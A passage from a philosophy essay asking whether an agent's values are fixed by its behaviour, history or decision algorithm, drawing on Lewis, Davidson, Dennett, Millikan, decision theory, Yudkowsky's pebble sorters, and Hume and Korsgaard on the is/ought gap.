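Perhaps we should look for values in the pattern of an agent's conduct. In his 1974 paper on radical interpretation, Lewis started with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked how they determine what Karl believes and wants. He answered, roughly, that Karl has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of his behaviour, given his history. Donald Davidson similarly argued that we can understand people's words and acts only if we take those people to be largely rational and right. Daniel Dennett held that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict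 what it does by treating it as a rational agent, a method he called the intentional stance.

These accounts allow for errors because they interpret an agent's behaviour as a whole. Suppose Priya has carried letters home on forty evenings and posted them on all but one, the twelfth of March. "She wants to post her letters except on the twelfth of March" fits every evening, but "She wants to post her letters" makes better sense of her. On the best interpretation, then, she failed that evening to do what she wanted.

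This is roughly how we judge one another in practice, and how we decide between the planner-reward pairs that fit the same smoker. In both cases, simplicity and fit don't determine what makes sense, so we need further assumptions about what a reasonable person would want. Lewis openly assumes, in his principle of charity, that we should represent Karl as believing what he *ought* to believe and wanting what he ought to want, which means roughly what we would have believed and wanted in his place. So we can derive from the best interpretation that Karl should have acted differently, but only because we put some views about what people should want into it.

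Dennett's version has this problem too, even though whether a prediction succeeds is a factual matter. To predict a chess player's moves by treating her as rational, we first have to work out what a rational player would do in her position. And if two interpretations predict equally well, as with the two farmers who always planted the same crops, there may be no fact about which one the agent should live up to.

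The interpretive approach also limits how often an agent can act against its own values. If those values are whatever makes the most sense of its conduct, they can't conflict with nearly everything it does. Davidson accepted this, and thought that we can make sense of irrationality only against a largely rational background. Other philosophers find this too optimistic, at least for people with a long addiction.

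### What the procedure is for

Ruth Millikan looked for the standard in a thing's history. On her view, a thing's *proper function* is what its ancestors did that explains why they were reproduced. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood and that is why there are hearts now. A thing can even have a function that it usually fails to perform. The function of sperm is to fertilize an egg, but very few do.

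Millikan applied this to Kripke's puzzle using male hoverflies, which catch females by turning in a way that depends on how fast the female's image crosses their eyes. We could invent a rival rule with an exception for a range of speeds no hoverfly has ever encountered, and all past chases would fit both rules. But the simple rule is enough to explain why the chases succeeded, and hence why hoverflies that chase this way exist. So there is a fact about which rule the flies are built to follow, even if some of them break it.

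This is a better answer than the appeal to loose wires, because it replaces a designer's intentions with natural selection. But functions depend on more than the algorithm. Dennett describes a vending machine that an American company builds to detect quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where the owner uses it to detect a local coin that the mechanism can't distinguish from a quarter. Although the mechanism stays the same, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake in America, while accepting a quarter is a mistake in Panama once the machine has its new job.

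Davidson imagined a more extreme case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of him. The copy has the same decision algorithm but no history, so on Millikan's account its organs have no proper functions and its thoughts have no content. If functions fix values, Davidson and the copy share an algorithm but differ in values, which is a counterexample to both the determination claim and the identity claim. But most people would say that the copy wanted something if it begged us not to hurt it, so the case probably counts more against the historical account than against the determination claim.

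Functions are also often the wrong standard. People probably like sugar because their ancestors who sought it out had more surviving children. Someone who uses contraception may be preventing several of her organs from doing what they are for, but she isn't failing by her own standards, and natural selection has no desires that she could fail to satisfy.

### Deciding without knowing what one will do

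So far, the question has been how an observer could find a standard that an agent might fail to meet. The question looks different to an agent that hasn't yet decided what to do.

Suppose a program has to send a cyclist along the canal, the main road or the hill. It scores them 4, 7 and 5 respectively and outputs "main road". Someone who read the code could have predicted this, but the program can't start from that prediction, because it determines which route it will choose only by comparing the scores.

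A program that started from a prediction, with the single instruction "predict what you will do, then do it", would be useless. Whether it predicted the canal or the hill, it would send the cyclist that way and the prediction would be correct, so the instruction wouldn't help it choose. "Do what your values recommend" has the same problem if an agent's values are its algorithm and the algorithm recommends whatever it outputs.

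In *Decision theory* and the essays around it, Anna Salamon describes algorithms that work like the first program. They list the acts they "could" take, estimate what "would" happen if they took each one, and select the act they "should" take, the one with the best expected result. In *Decision theory*, each "could" is one setting of whichever point in the causal diagram the agent considers changing. When we say the program could have chosen the canal, we can mean just that the canal was one of the alternatives it compared, whether or not the laws of physics left that choice open.

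This gives an unpredictable future no special role in choice. A chess program is deterministic, yet the rules of chess specify exactly what to vary when it considers a move. Outside games, as in the dispute about Frank's glass of water, it is harder to know what to hold fixed.

The problem is worse for an agent reasoning about its own program, because the program's output of "main road" is a mathematical fact. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about needs *counterpossibles*, which are claims about what would happen if something logically impossible were true. They want a precise account of a process that takes a description of a problem and some preferences and identifies the best available decision. Nobody could run such a process, but they think defining it would show that we understood what a good decision is. On their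 approach, the best decision depends on the problem and the preferences, not on what any actual agent does.

Not every agent compares alternatives. A thermostat keeps a room warm without representing what would happen if it stayed off, and the three-line vacuum program responds to dirt without evaluating other actions. An observer can say what they should do, but they don't use "should" to decide. A commenter on *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* associates "could" with beliefs, which concern what the environment allows, and "should" with values, which concern what the agent selects. He adds that the roles swap when we change perspective, so my values become part of your beliefs. Someone reading the cyclist's program treats its choice as a fact about the world, but the program still has to compute that choice.

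The program chose the main road both because of how electrons moved in a chip and because the main road had the highest score. The physical explanation doesn't make the scores irrelevant, since the program would have chosen differently if they had been different. Even if the program never makes a mistake, it isn't trivially true that it does what it should, because the scores determine which route is best and the program's output then agrees with them.

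Someone who thinks values are the algorithm can accept all of this. The program picks the route with the highest score without considering what its values are, and we describe the whole procedure as its values. The identity claim could be true even though it doesn't help an agent decide, just as a criterion of rightness can be correct even if nobody should use it to make decisions. But "main road" is the right answer because of the scores, not because the program gives that answer. If a bug made the program output "hill", the main road would still have scored 7. A defender of the identity claim can still call the whole program the agent's values, but she needs something narrower to explain how the agent's choices can be right or wrong.

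### Morality as a fixed question

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a similar answer to the worry that morality is just whatever people's brains make them think they should do. In effect, he thinks people who ask what they should do are like the robot whose goal depended on whether 2,021 is prime, a question its faulty program could answer wrongly. A human brain imperfectly computes the answer to a particular question about such things as happiness, fairness and freedom, and "should" refers to that question, not to whatever answer the brain produces.

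Yudkowsky's view explains why we don't think a drug could make murder right. Suppose a pill would make Priya want to kill people. If "should" meant "whatever my brain recommends at the time", she should kill after taking the pill. On Yudkowsky's view, the pill would change which question her brain answered but not the answer to the original question, so killing would still be wrong and she has a good reason not to take the pill.

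He illustrates the idea with an imaginary species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. They accept heaps of 7 and 13 and knock down heaps of 8, and they argue about large heaps without realizing that what they care about is whether the number is prime. A clever enough machine could tell them that a heap of 1,957 is incorrect, because 1,957 is 19 × 103. They could all be wrong about that heap, even though nothing outside their own concerns makes primes matter.

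This is probably the best available account for someone who wants values to be an algorithm, because it treats them as an abstract computation and still allows any brain to get the answer wrong. But it doesn't identify Priya's values with the algorithm that selects her acts. That algorithm includes her forgetfulness, which isn't part of the abstract computation her brain carries out imperfectly. To separate the two, we need to know which computation she is running badly, and Kripke's sceptic said we couldn't learn that from her behaviour.

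Yudkowsky's view also has the odd consequence that two speakers who seem to disagree about what one should do may not be contradicting each other. If a pebble sorter says "you should never leave eight pebbles in a heap" and Priya says it's fine to, she can still agree that eight isn't prime, and the pebble sorter can agree that the heap makes nobody unhappy. Each is moved by the answer to a different question. This is plausible for pebbles, but harder to accept when two people disagree about whether to eat animals, since they think they are arguing about the same thing. Yudkowsky can say that humans are similar enough to share a single question, but that is an empirical claim and not obviously true.

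### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the change. He thought that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that nobody had shown how to deduce it from the others. The same step occurs in the first premise of the argument about Priya, which is that an agent *should* do what its values recommend. The other three premises are only about what an agent's values are and how they lead to action.

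Suppose a niece wants her aunt's money more than anything else, and arsenic is the surest way to get it. She can count as wanting the money on every account in this section, because she has wanted it for years, she would still want it if she were calm and well informed, and the desire explains her visits well. In one sense, then, she should buy arsenic, because that act ranks highest by her values. We can derive this from facts about her, just as we can derive from the scores that the main road is the best route. But "should" in this sense means only that arsenic is the best way to get what she wants.

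When people say the niece "should" do something, they often also mean that she has a reason to do it, or that she would be open to criticism if she didn't. Philosophers disagree about whether wanting something, even something harmless, is enough for that. In her essay on instrumental reason, Korsgaard argues that philosophers in Hume's tradition can't explain how the principle "take the means to your ends" guides anyone, and that rationalists can't explain how it moves anyone to act. She concludes that the principle's authority must come from the agent's autonomy, and that we can't be required to take the means to our ends unless we are also required to have certain ends. If Korsgaard is right, the niece's desire alone doesn't give her even a weak reason to buy arsenic.

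*Against All Reason?* defends Hume by arguing that no norm of reason requires us to take the means to our ends. It claims that such a norm would have to pass two tests, "reasonable expectation" and "possible violation", and that no version passes both. Any requirement to take particular means therefore comes from desires. On this view, someone who ignores the obvious means to her end goes against something she wants but violates no further norm.

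The two sides disagree about what a want can require of the person who has it. A complete description of an agent's algorithm wouldn't settle that, even with a perfect method for reading the agent's wants from it. We would know what the niece wants and which shop she will go to. We could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether she ought to leave her aunt alone or whether the only "ought" that applies to her is the one about arsenic.
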